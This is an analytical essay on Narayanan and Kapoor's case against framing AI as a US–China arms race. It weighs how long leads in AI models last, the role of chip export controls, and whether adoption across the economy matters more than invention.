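# Arvind Narayanan's case against the US–China AI arms race framing

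## The race framing and what Narayanan objects to

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, writes a newsletter on AI, formerly called *AI Snake Oil*, with Sayash Kapoor. They reject the idea that the United States and China are competing to build the most capable AI and that the winner will gain a lasting advantage. This idea, called the "race framing" here, has support in both American parties.

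Their objection comes from a longer argument in their essay "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, general-purpose technologies that many sectors can use and that bring benefits as those sectors reorganise around them. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this view with the expectation of superintelligence, an AI far more able than people and perhaps beyond their control. Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated the thesis and answered readers who had taken "normal" to mean minor. They expect AI to have profound effects, but over decades. They also concede that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

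### What the proponents say

The Trump administration gave the race framing its most official form in July 2025, when the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* described the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan's introduction says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits", and it compares the AI race to the space race, which America won. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, annotated the introduction in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025). In *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, a summary for the security and law site Lawfare, Ford (2025) named China as the opponent, writing that the plan aims at American supremacy in the race.

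Democrats had made the same case six months earlier. In January 2025, the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a chatbot that had cost far less to develop than its American rivals. In *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, recalled the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 and warned that a country behind on AI "will fall behind everywhere", in its economy, military, science and schools. The finish line in his version of the race is artificial general intelligence (AGI), and he said DeepSeek's success would be nothing next to China reaching it first. AGI has many definitions; a common one is a single system that can do all economically valuable work.

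This is a serious argument. If one technology improves research, weapons and industry at once, a country that lags in it may lag in all three. And if the largest supplier sets the standards everyone else builds on, an early lead could be hard to undo.

People have also used the race framing for quite different ends. The White House plan calls for less regulation of AI companies, faster permits for data centres and chip factories, a bigger electricity grid, exports of American AI to allies, and tighter enforcement of export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips to China. In *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump’s Reckless Decision To Allow Sales*, Schumer used the framing against the president, attacking Trump's approval of exports of Nvidia's H200 chips on the ground that they would help China to win. People who share the framing can therefore disagree about whether to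 sell China the chips. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, gave a less charitable account of the framing's appeal in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." According to the same article, some advocates sincerely believe in the race, while others want government contracts, looser rules or investment returns.

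By late 2026, the US and China were holding talks even as people still described them as racing each other on AI. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, and Liu and Widder (2026) noted in mid-November, in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, that the two were about to meet again in Shenzhen and continue their dialogue on AI.

### Four stages from the laboratory to the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor think the race framing emphasizes the wrong part of a long process, which they divide into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods and models. Innovation, which they define narrowly, is turning those models into products and applications. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a technology. Diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption grows, and it can require changes to laws, social norms and the structure of firms.

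In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan follows one example through all four stages. The invention is the large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text and can write prose and computer code. The innovation is a code editor with such a model built in. Adoption begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps. The last stage is "extreme personalization", presumably a world in which people routinely use software made just for them. A better model would not be enough to bring that about, because people would also have to learn what to ask for, and firms that now sell one program to a million customers would have to find another way to make money.

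Each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that OpenAI had offered models that reason at length before they answer for nearly a year, but hardly anyone was using them. Use rose sharply in 2025, when ChatGPT began picking the model automatically, a product change that counts as innovation in their sense. The later stages are slower still. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to work out how to lay out a factory around it.

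Harm also comes late in the chain, when people use a tool. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes medical software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Nobody could have predicted its benefit or harm from the test score. One signal it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who has yet to notice the disease.

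On this view of AI, a race to invent is a contest over the shortest stage of the process. Suppose that one country's models are six months ahead, and that an economy needs twenty years to reorganise around them. (These figures are invented; Narayanan and Kapoor offer none.) The lead is then 2.5 per cent of the total time, and a rival that is even slightly better at the later stages will overtake. Governments would do better to worry about deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that both the benefits and the risks arise there, and that institutions have many opportunities to shape them.

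The arithmetic fails if an invention can produce a sudden jump, as Schumer's finishing line assumes. *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, disputes that assumption and calls nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI. It argues that an AI system's effects depend on the environment people build around it, so no one can tell when it is released whether it will be transformative. If this is right, there is no moment at which one country has reached AGI and the other has not.

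The argument also fails if a lead compounds through recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. A six-month lead might grow to two years and then become too large for any rival to close. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the superintelligence scenario *AI 2027* who replied to the essay at length, considers this a crux of the disagreement, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not. In 2025 they doubted that the field was anywhere near recursive self-improvement, but their main answer is that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside the system, where no improvement to its design can remove them. This is the most vulnerable point in their position. It is plausible for hospitals and courts but much less obviously true of AI research, where the developer of the model is also its first user and needs nobody's permission to adopt it.

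Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow timelines because they think AI's effects lag behind its capabilities, not because they expect capabilities to stall. An impressive new model is therefore evidence against their view only if its effects also arrive quickly. They say this in their guide and apply the same rule to disappointing models. They thought readers who came to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing had misunderstood the thesis.

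In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that talk of a US–China race was "strongly focused on model development". That criticism fits Schumer's speech better than it fits the plan the White House published three months later. The plan calls for "the most powerful AI systems in the world", but it also says that "it is the uses of technology that create economic growth", a view Narayanan and Kapoor share. It includes measures to speed up adoption in the economy, in government and in the Department of Defense. It also encourages open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, which would make little sense if the government thought everything depended on keeping its models from a rival.

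### Two meanings of "arms race"

Narayanan and Kapoor use "arms race" differently from policymakers in Washington, so readers can easily mistake their answer about one kind of race for an answer about the other.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay defines an AI arms race as competitors deploying increasingly powerful AI "with inadequate oversight and control". The danger is that reckless actors drive out careful ones. Among companies, the essay treats this as an old problem with a known remedy. American meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat operators all competed at the expense of safety while others bore the consequences, until regulation made the companies bear them. In self-driving cars, Waymo, the careful company, has so far done best, while Cruise fell behind after losing its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

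They see no straightforward reason to expect such a race between countries. If a government allows unsafe AI products, the accidents happen mostly at home, so it gains little by being more careless than its rival. They compare AI with nuclear power, which countries did not race to build as they had raced to build nuclear weapons. Fear of local accidents produced a backlash that held the industry back. They call the US–China rhetoric "shrill" and doubt that it had slowed regulation in either country, since American state legislators introduced some 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens. They allow that a government in a great-power conflict might accept accidents at home to make its AI industry the global winner, but they saw no sign of this in April 2025.

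The argument is narrower than it seems, because the essay leaves out military AI and this passage leaves out cyberattacks on foreign countries. The premise that accidents stay within a country's borders is also weaker for products that the country exports, and the White House wants the whole world to adopt American AI. Some applications that rely on an American model will be abroad, and the essay itself warns elsewhere that when many applications rely on one model, they all share its flaws.

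Washington usually uses "arms race" differently, to mean a contest for technological leadership. Someone can accept all the points about meatpackers and power stations and still believe that the United States must stay ahead of China. The passage on countries doesn't address that view.

Two other passages in the essay count against the race framing, though neither mentions China. The first argues against nonproliferation, the essay's term for policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, and says that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. The second, a short passage on diffusion, cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding on how much countries differ in their capacity to put new technology to use. Applying these passages to the US–China rivalry is an inference, but a fair one, because Narayanan has applied the first argument to it himself. He told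 MIT Technology Review that the idea of an AI arms race between the two countries "verges on absurd" because the know-how behind powerful models spreads too fast for one country to keep it to itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not seem to have written a full treatment of the US–China AI race, and an interview remark is a thin basis for a position on so large a subject. In *At a glance*, they recommend foundational essays to readers of their newsletter, which cover topics such as the future of work, AGI and the case for extraordinary government intervention. They mention the rivalry with China mostly as an example in their work.

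### The claims to test

Their case against the race framing therefore has to be pieced together. It consists of three claims, and the texts support some more firmly than others.

The first claim is that leads in AI models do not last. Narayanan has said this directly about the United States and China, and it is the easiest claim to check, since one can measure the gap between the two countries' models and whether it is closing. The second claim is that national advantage comes more from using AI across the economy than from inventing it. This follows from the four stages and from the authors' appeal to Ding. It could be true even if the first claim were false, because a country might hold a long lead in models and get little from it.

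The last claim is that acting on the race framing does harm. Transformer makes the broad version of this claim, reporting that the race narrative distorts debate over AI governance in both countries and undermines cooperation between them. Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower claim, that nonproliferation concentrates the market for AI models and leaves society more brittle when something goes wrong. Critics of the race most often allege that its rhetoric has weakened regulation, but Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the evidence on this was unclear.

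## Can a country keep a lead in AI models?

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that leads in AI models do not last. They have good evidence that nobody can keep the know-how behind the models secret for long. But their claim also depends on a rival with the know-how needing nothing else that is hard to get, and their evidence for that is much weaker.

### Why the know-how spreads

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that governments could not enforce nonproliferation. Many organisations publish their complete code, data and training methods, so a newcomer has little to rediscover. Training a state-of-the-art model is expensive, but governments and rich companies can afford it, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost. Stopping the spread would require unprecedented international cooperation, and governments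 would have to monitor smaller and smaller data centres as training got cheaper.

A month later, the AI Snake Oil essay *AGI is not a milestone* applied the argument to China, in reply to the idea that the first country to build AGI will dominate the world. Hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, in private companies rather than government laboratories, and the essay argued that keeping secrets among so many is infeasible. It put Chinese companies "at most 6-12 months behind" and predicted that the US and China would stay roughly level. It also suggested that DeepSeek's success surprised analysts because they were thinking of nuclear weapons and underestimated how easily AI capabilities spread.

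Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the nuclear comparison in May 2026, in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It was partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no such physical bottleneck in AI, and they write that hostile states can match the most capable models "within months". AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* separately argues that the nuclear analogy inflates hopes of controlling the spread of models.

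### From o1 to R1

Know-how can spread through published papers, open weights, researchers who change jobs, and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Just knowing that something works can also help others reproduce it. The best-known case is OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model released in preview in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which Dario Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* had essentially replicated o1. Amodei runs Anthropic, an American AI company, and is a leading advocate of chip controls, so he had no reason to exaggerate DeepSeek's achievement.

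Other companies probably learned most from seeing that the approach behind OpenAI's o1 worked. OpenAI showed users o1's final answers but not its reasoning, so outsiders had little to copy directly, but they could see that the approach paid off in mathematics and coding. It was also simple to describe. A developer takes an ordinary model trained on internet text and adds a second stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and reward to produce chains of thought. Amodei says several companies managed this at about the same time because the second stage was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. DeepSeek already had a strong base model, V3, built with what Amodei called genuine and impressive engineering innovations, and turning V3 into R1 was probably very cheap.

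DeepSeek then described its training method in a paper and published the weights, so anyone could download a reasoning model. Amodei took no position on reports that DeepSeek had also distilled Western models. As for researchers changing jobs, Narayanan and Kapoor ask advocates of nonproliferation whether they would stop people who build frontier AI from moving between countries, which few governments would want to do.

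R1 may have matched o1 less closely than its reputation suggests. On the tasks tested in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, it did not catch up with o1, and neither did an improved R1 in May 2025 or the Chinese models that followed that summer. Amodei called early 2025 a temporary "crossover point" and predicted that fewer companies would keep up once the second stage of training cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

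### How large is the gap now?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent measurement. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index designed for comparisons over time. By this method, R1 was 130 days behind. The best open-weight model now, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December. China leads among models that anyone can download, since the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

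Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general capability. In October its researcher Alexander Barry put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, comparing closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions.

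The difference between public and private tests matters because a developer can tune a model to a public test, either on purpose or by letting the questions slip into the training data. A follower eager to show that it has caught up has more reason to do this. If so, the private tests are the better guide, and the shorter lags understate how far behind the followers are. The date of measurement also matters, because a model's lag is lowest on release day and grows by a day every day until its developer releases the next one. Kimi's lag went from 64 days to 93 this way, without the model getting any worse.

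These numbers compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they only approximate the gap between the United States and China. Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models closed, which would make China look further behind than it is. Raschka's count could also make China look closer than it is, because it includes only publicly available models, and American companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, so for a time no comparison of public models would have included it.

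The same lag in months can also mean very different gaps in ability, depending on how fast models are improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from METR, a research group that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. It found that open models trailed closed ones by about 4.4 months, while the task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months. Closed models could therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the doubling time halved and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about three. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. If he is right, a three-month lag is a larger gap in ability than it was in 2025.

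The followers are still behind on all of these measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 when it came out, but a month later it scored 337 against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Mozilla writes that the gap "resets every release cycle", and Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up". Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May 2025 that American companies should not expect a lasting advantage. That is true of any particular model, but so far it has not been true of the country, because American companies have kept renewing a short lead.

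### The case for chips as the bottleneck

Some technological leads have lasted much longer than a few months. The most advanced chips require lithography machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells them. ASML has led its field for about two decades. China was investing heavily in its chip industry years before the United States restricted chip exports, but it still cannot make these machines. They can't be copied the way a file can. Suppliers and engineers who have spent their careers on these machines hold much of the knowledge needed to build them, and that knowledge is hard to get from published papers.

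AI models run on the chips that these machines make, so advocates of export controls reject the comparison with uranium. They argue that AI does have a physical bottleneck in compute, the computing power needed to train and run models. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a two-part strategy in which chip controls restrict China's supply of compute while American industrial policy and partnerships with other countries expand everyone else's.

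Amodei's essay on DeepSeek answers the point about falling costs by arguing that they do not make frontier models cheaper to train. If a $10 million model solves 40 per cent of a set of coding tasks, and a new method makes training twice as efficient, the same model then costs $5 million. But the leading companies still spend as much as before, or more, because a better model is worth so much. Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. China's government has the money, but that is not enough if companies are not allowed to sell it the chips.

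On this view, R1 shows very little about whether export controls work. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. Amodei guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the big American AI companies had. Some of the chips were legal, some had probably shipped before a ban, and some appeared to have been smuggled. He argued that a country can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $100 billion.

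Anthropic's *2028* (2026) updates the case with an analysis which found that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have stayed close anyway by getting round the export controls. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which was legal because export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Chinese companies have also used thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models. Anthropic argues that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing these routes.

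*AGI is not a milestone* says that proponents of export controls admit the controls will widen the gap by no more than a few months. Some proponents may have admitted this, but Amodei had already written in January 2025 that a temporary lead might become a durable one, and Anthropic's figure is in years.

A rough calculation suggests that a lead of 12 to 24 months is plausible. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Amodei guessed in 2025 that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a country with one eleventh of the compute could match a given American model once the requirement fell elevenfold, which would take log 11 / log 4 years, or about 21 months. If its stock of chips also grew two and a half times a year, the wait would be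 a little over 12 months. The calculation assumes that the follower learns every new method immediately and puts the same share of its chips into training a single model as the United States does. Slower learning would lengthen the wait, and distillation would shorten it.

Chips, like uranium, are a real bottleneck for a country that wants to reach some level of ability first. They are much less of one for a country content to reach it later, because the number of chips required keeps falling, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall comparably. Once someone has trained a model and published its weights, nobody else needs to train it again. So chip controls could keep China a year or two behind for as long as the imbalance in compute lasted, but they could not stop it from eventually getting any given ability.

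### Do the controls work?

One reason to be wary of Anthropic's argument is that the company sells models that compete with the Chinese ones and would gain from their absence. The argument is also hard to refute, because a growing gap can be taken as a sign that the controls are working and a small one as a sign that they are leaking. Evidence is mixed on Amodei's prediction that fewer companies would soon be at the "crossover point". By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at release than R1 had been, contrary to what Amodei expected. *How far behind are open models?*, which used private tests, found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1, which fits his prediction.

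China has far less compute than the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Narayanan and Kapoor might read the small gap between American and Chinese models as proof that know-how matters more than chips, while Anthropic reads it as proof that Chinese companies are using many chips outside China. Counting the chips inside each country cannot settle which reading is right.

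A new American rule may help the United States keep a lead. Since 19 November 2026, the rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly got computing power this way. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all overseas compute.

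Less frequent releases could widen the gap considerably even if each new model were as good as before. Suppose Moonshot always releases a model two months behind the frontier. Its lag would grow to eight months before the next model arrives if it releases one every six months, and to 14 months if it releases one every year. Models from other Chinese developers would partly fill the wait, but several of those developers also rent chips abroad.

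The report about Moonshot is the best evidence against the strong form of Narayanan's claim. Moonshot has the know-how, since it built the best open-weight model in the world, yet it apparently still expects to slow down by half without American chips. But this is one company's expectation, passed on anonymously, about a complete loss of access that a licensing rule may never cause. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out two weeks before the rule took effect, so current measurements don't show its effect. If the controls matter as much as their advocates believe, the gap should widen noticeably during 2027.

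### The reply to Thompson

The May 2026 essay answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who admired "AI as Normal Technology" but doubted that AI's risks were normal. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) raised the possibility that the first country whose AI can improve itself might gain a lasting advantage in global power. He also wrote that he could understand a plan to treat AI as normal and let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China.

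Narayanan and Kapoor declined to defend chip sales. They called the controls "a modest intervention", noted that countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods to protect a lead, and said that reasonable people can disagree about where to draw the line. They objected that controls do little to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, because open-weight models and paid access put nearly everyone within a few months of the frontier.

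Evidence from cybersecurity supports their view. Anthropic says Mythos Preview, the model it restricted in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. By November, Bogaart and colleagues had reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 had an easier task because it worked backwards from fixes that had not yet reached users, but criminals can do that too. A Chinese company built the model and gave it away even though chip controls had been in force for years.

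The essay softens Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 position. That year they listed hardware export controls first among their examples of nonproliferation, an approach they told policymakers to reject. A year later they treated the same controls as ordinary trade policy and instead opposed licensing regimes and limits on open-weight models. Their reasoning changed less than their tone, since they still think nonproliferation gains a few months at most. But they now distinguish between using chip controls to stop dangerous capabilities and using them to stay ahead of a rival, and they object mainly to the first.

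They did not say whether chip controls can keep a country ahead, and they did not discuss Thompson's fear that a lead in models might help a country get further ahead.

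## Does national advantage come from using AI?

A country with the best AI models still has to turn them into growth or power. Narayanan and Kapoor think this depends mostly on how widely people use AI. To compare countries, they rely on Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding argues from the histories of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan that technological leadership comes less from breakthroughs than from spreading new technology across the economy. He discussed what this means for the US–China rivalry on Good Authority's podcast *Who will win the AI race?* (December 2025).

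### Ding's theory and the Soviet Union

Ding separates a country's "innovation capacity", its ability to produce breakthroughs new to the world, from its "diffusion capacity", its ability to spread and adopt them. (What he calls innovation is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor call invention.) The two often go together, because a pioneer has a head start in adopting its own invention and outsiders lack some of the unwritten knowledge behind it. But a country can be stronger in one than the other, because countries borrow from each other. In his testimony to a Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) cited an estimate that 93 per cent of the growth in rich countries' total factor productivity (the output they get from given amounts of labour and capital) came from knowledge that originated abroad.

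In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), Ding uses the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970 as a cautionary example. By 1970 the country spent a larger share of its national product on research and development than any other, and American policymakers worried that it was producing about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. Yet one comparison of countries across nine fields ranked the Soviet Union first at pioneering new technology and last at adopting it. The CIA concluded in 1969 that no major branch of Soviet industry used technology as advanced, on average, as its Western counterparts did. By the 1970s Soviet productivity growth was slowing, and it was clear that Western observers had overestimated the country. Schumer recalled Sputnik as a warning against falling behind, but Ding sees it as a warning against judging a rival by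 its breakthroughs.

The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it might seem, because a planned economy can slow down for many reasons, and poor adoption may have been a symptom of deeper problems. The Soviet Union also remained a military superpower throughout. Ding told the senators that his argument is about economic growth, and that breakthroughs may matter more for military power, prestige and control over supply chains.

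Ding thinks China has the same weakness. He sorted the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries, into measures of innovation capacity, such as the quality of a country's top three universities, and measures of diffusion capacity, such as the links between its universities and businesses. In the 2020 index, China's average rank for innovation capacity was 13.8, close to America's 11.9. For diffusion capacity, China's average rank was 47.2 and America's was 26.9. Ding also counted the universities that employed at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference, and found 29 in China and 159 in the United States. He chose this low threshold because adoption depends on large numbers of ordinary engineers who can fit AI to particular industries.

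All of these figures are at least five years old, and figures about AI go out of date quickly. In the same testimony, Ding repeated his view that Chinese language models were "years, not months" behind. Sixteen months later, DeepSeek released R1, only four months after OpenAI's o1. An economy's capacity to adopt technology probably changes more slowly than the quality of its best model, but it may well have changed since 2020.

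### Users and hours

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet obstacles like those that delayed the gains from electricity for nearly 40 years. Factory owners had to change the layout of their factories, and they also had to change how they hired and trained people, because workers had more autonomy in the redesigned factories. Nobody knew in advance how to do this, so firms in each industry had to experiment.

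Figures in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay show how early AI was in this process. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. This use was estimated to raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Dividing either productivity figure by the matching share of hours gives 25 per cent, so the estimate implies that people were a quarter more productive while using AI, but used it for too little of their work to have much effect on the economy.

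Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in things that become more valuable as automation spreads, but that companies neglect because everyone shares the benefit. They recommend training workers, teaching people about AI, digitising records and opening government data. A more reliable electricity grid would help with both training and running models. Clear rules can also speed up adoption. A US law passed in 2000 made electronic signatures valid, which helped people trust online transactions, and drone use rose rapidly after the aviation regulator set out requirements in 2016. Ding adds community colleges and centres that help small businesses adopt AI, and a government could do all of this without having the world's best model.

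### Which country uses AI more?

China has more AI users than the United States, but it is unclear which country uses AI more intensively. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports the official count from the China Internet Network Information Center, which found more than 700 million users of generative AI by the end of June 2026, a penetration rate of over 50 per cent. This rate appears to be a share of the whole population, including children, because the centre's December 2025 figures, reported by Global Times as 602 million users and 42.8 per cent, imply a population of 1.4 billion.

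Microsoft instead measures the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product in a given period. It estimates this partly from anonymised data on more than a billion Windows devices, and adjusts for people who use other devices. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reported estimates of 26.3 per cent for the United States and 15.4 per cent for China in the first half of 2025.

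These two counts of Chinese users are hard to reconcile. The Chinese centre counted 515 million users in June 2025, a figure cited in ThePrint's *China's AI Push has scale. But substance?* That is about 37 per cent of the population, more than twice Microsoft's share for roughly the same time. Microsoft's figure may be too low, since many Chinese people use AI through phone apps, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) carries a warning that the data cover parts of China poorly. American figures also vary. China Innovation Watch's *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026) puts use at 54.6 per cent in the United States and 42.8 per cent in China, while Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts American use at 31.3 per cent in the first quarter of the year. The two American estimates are 23 points apart, about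 twice the gap between the countries in either comparison.

User counts are also a poor measure of how much people do with AI. In May 2026, 499 million people used China's AI apps, for an average of 183 minutes each that month, according to TechNode's *QuestMobile China's AI-native apps reach 499 million monthly active users* (2026). That is about six minutes a day, in two-minute sessions. The count excludes AI built into phones and other software. People's Daily reported in *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026) that 76 per cent of all Chinese users ask AI questions, but only 32.5 per cent use it for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides.

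Figures for Chinese industry are even harder to interpret. China Innovation Watch cites data showing that AI use in industry rose from 9.6 to 47.5 per cent in 2025, but People's Daily reported that just over 30 per cent of larger manufacturers used AI in June 2026. The two figures probably measure different things. A fivefold rise in a year is also hard to reconcile with the history of electrification, unless a factory counts as using AI as soon as someone there starts using a chatbot.

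China's government has nonetheless made adoption its explicit aim in its "AI Plus" plan, launched in August 2025. According to Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026), Professor Gong Ke told a panel at Davos that the plan calls for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. Gong also said, in the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, that the plan mentions neither AGI nor chips. If so, the plan is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view than anything in Schumer's speech is.

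A target does not guarantee that firms will use AI well. Guo and Xu (2026) argue in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* that weak demand, overcapacity and persistent deflation will hold China back. Singer writes in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that the plan could produce huge growth but also speed up social unrest. But technology executives and investors quoted in Shen's *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* say China is ahead in getting AI apps to ordinary users.

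Microsoft's ranking is another reason not to measure national advantage by how many people use AI. The United Arab Emirates ranks first, with a usage rate of 70.1 per cent, and the United States ranks 21st, yet few people would call the Emirates the stronger AI power. Its residents may well be gaining more from AI per head, but national advantage also depends on a country's size and what its firms do with the technology.

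### When wider use beats a better model

The essay's figures suggest that an economy's gain from AI equals the quality of its models (how much more productive people are while using them) multiplied by the share of work for which people use them. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| | Quality | Share of work | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, better model | 30% | 4% | 1.2% |
| Country B, wider use | 25% | 6% | 1.5% |
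| A with a much better model | 50% | 4% | 2.0% |
| A if the better model also doubles use | 30% | 8% | 2.4% |

Country B benefits more from AI at first. Country A's model is 1.2 times as good, but A uses AI for 4 per cent of its work, so B stays ahead as long as it uses AI for more than 4.8 per cent. This example illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. When the shares are this low, a country can gain far more by using AI for more of its work than by having a slightly better model.

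The result reverses if A's model is good enough. If its quality were 50 per cent, B would need to use AI for more than 8 per cent of its work to keep up. The result also reverses if better models get more use, as in the last row, which Narayanan and Kapoor have given a reason to expect. They blame unreliability for much of the difficulty of building useful AI agents, so a more reliable model should raise the share of work done with AI as well as the quality. That would make invention and adoption less separate than the four stages suggest.

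On the other hand, B may be able to use A's model. American companies already use Chinese models. Singer writes that Alibaba's Qwen has become popular with some of the leading companies in Silicon Valley. Those companies share the benefit of a model that Alibaba paid to develop.

A country that relies on another's models takes a risk, because its firms can keep running the models they have downloaded but have no right to the next version. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) refers to public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on China's advanced models, although company leaders said the government had not pressed them to close their models.

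### If AI speeds up its own development

In the AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and his colleagues argue that the most aggressive users determine the speed of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay concentrates too much on the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another found that use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. AI is general enough, and similar enough to a human assistant, that people can start using it without waiting for their institutions. Alexander and his colleagues also doubt that hours of use are the right measure of adoption, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

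These examples show that people can start using AI very quickly, but not that they have reorganised their work around it. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still treats patients in much the same way, like a factory owner who buys an electric motor and leaves the machines where they were. But the surveys and the factory example are weak evidence about AI far more capable than today's, which is what Alexander and his colleagues have in mind.

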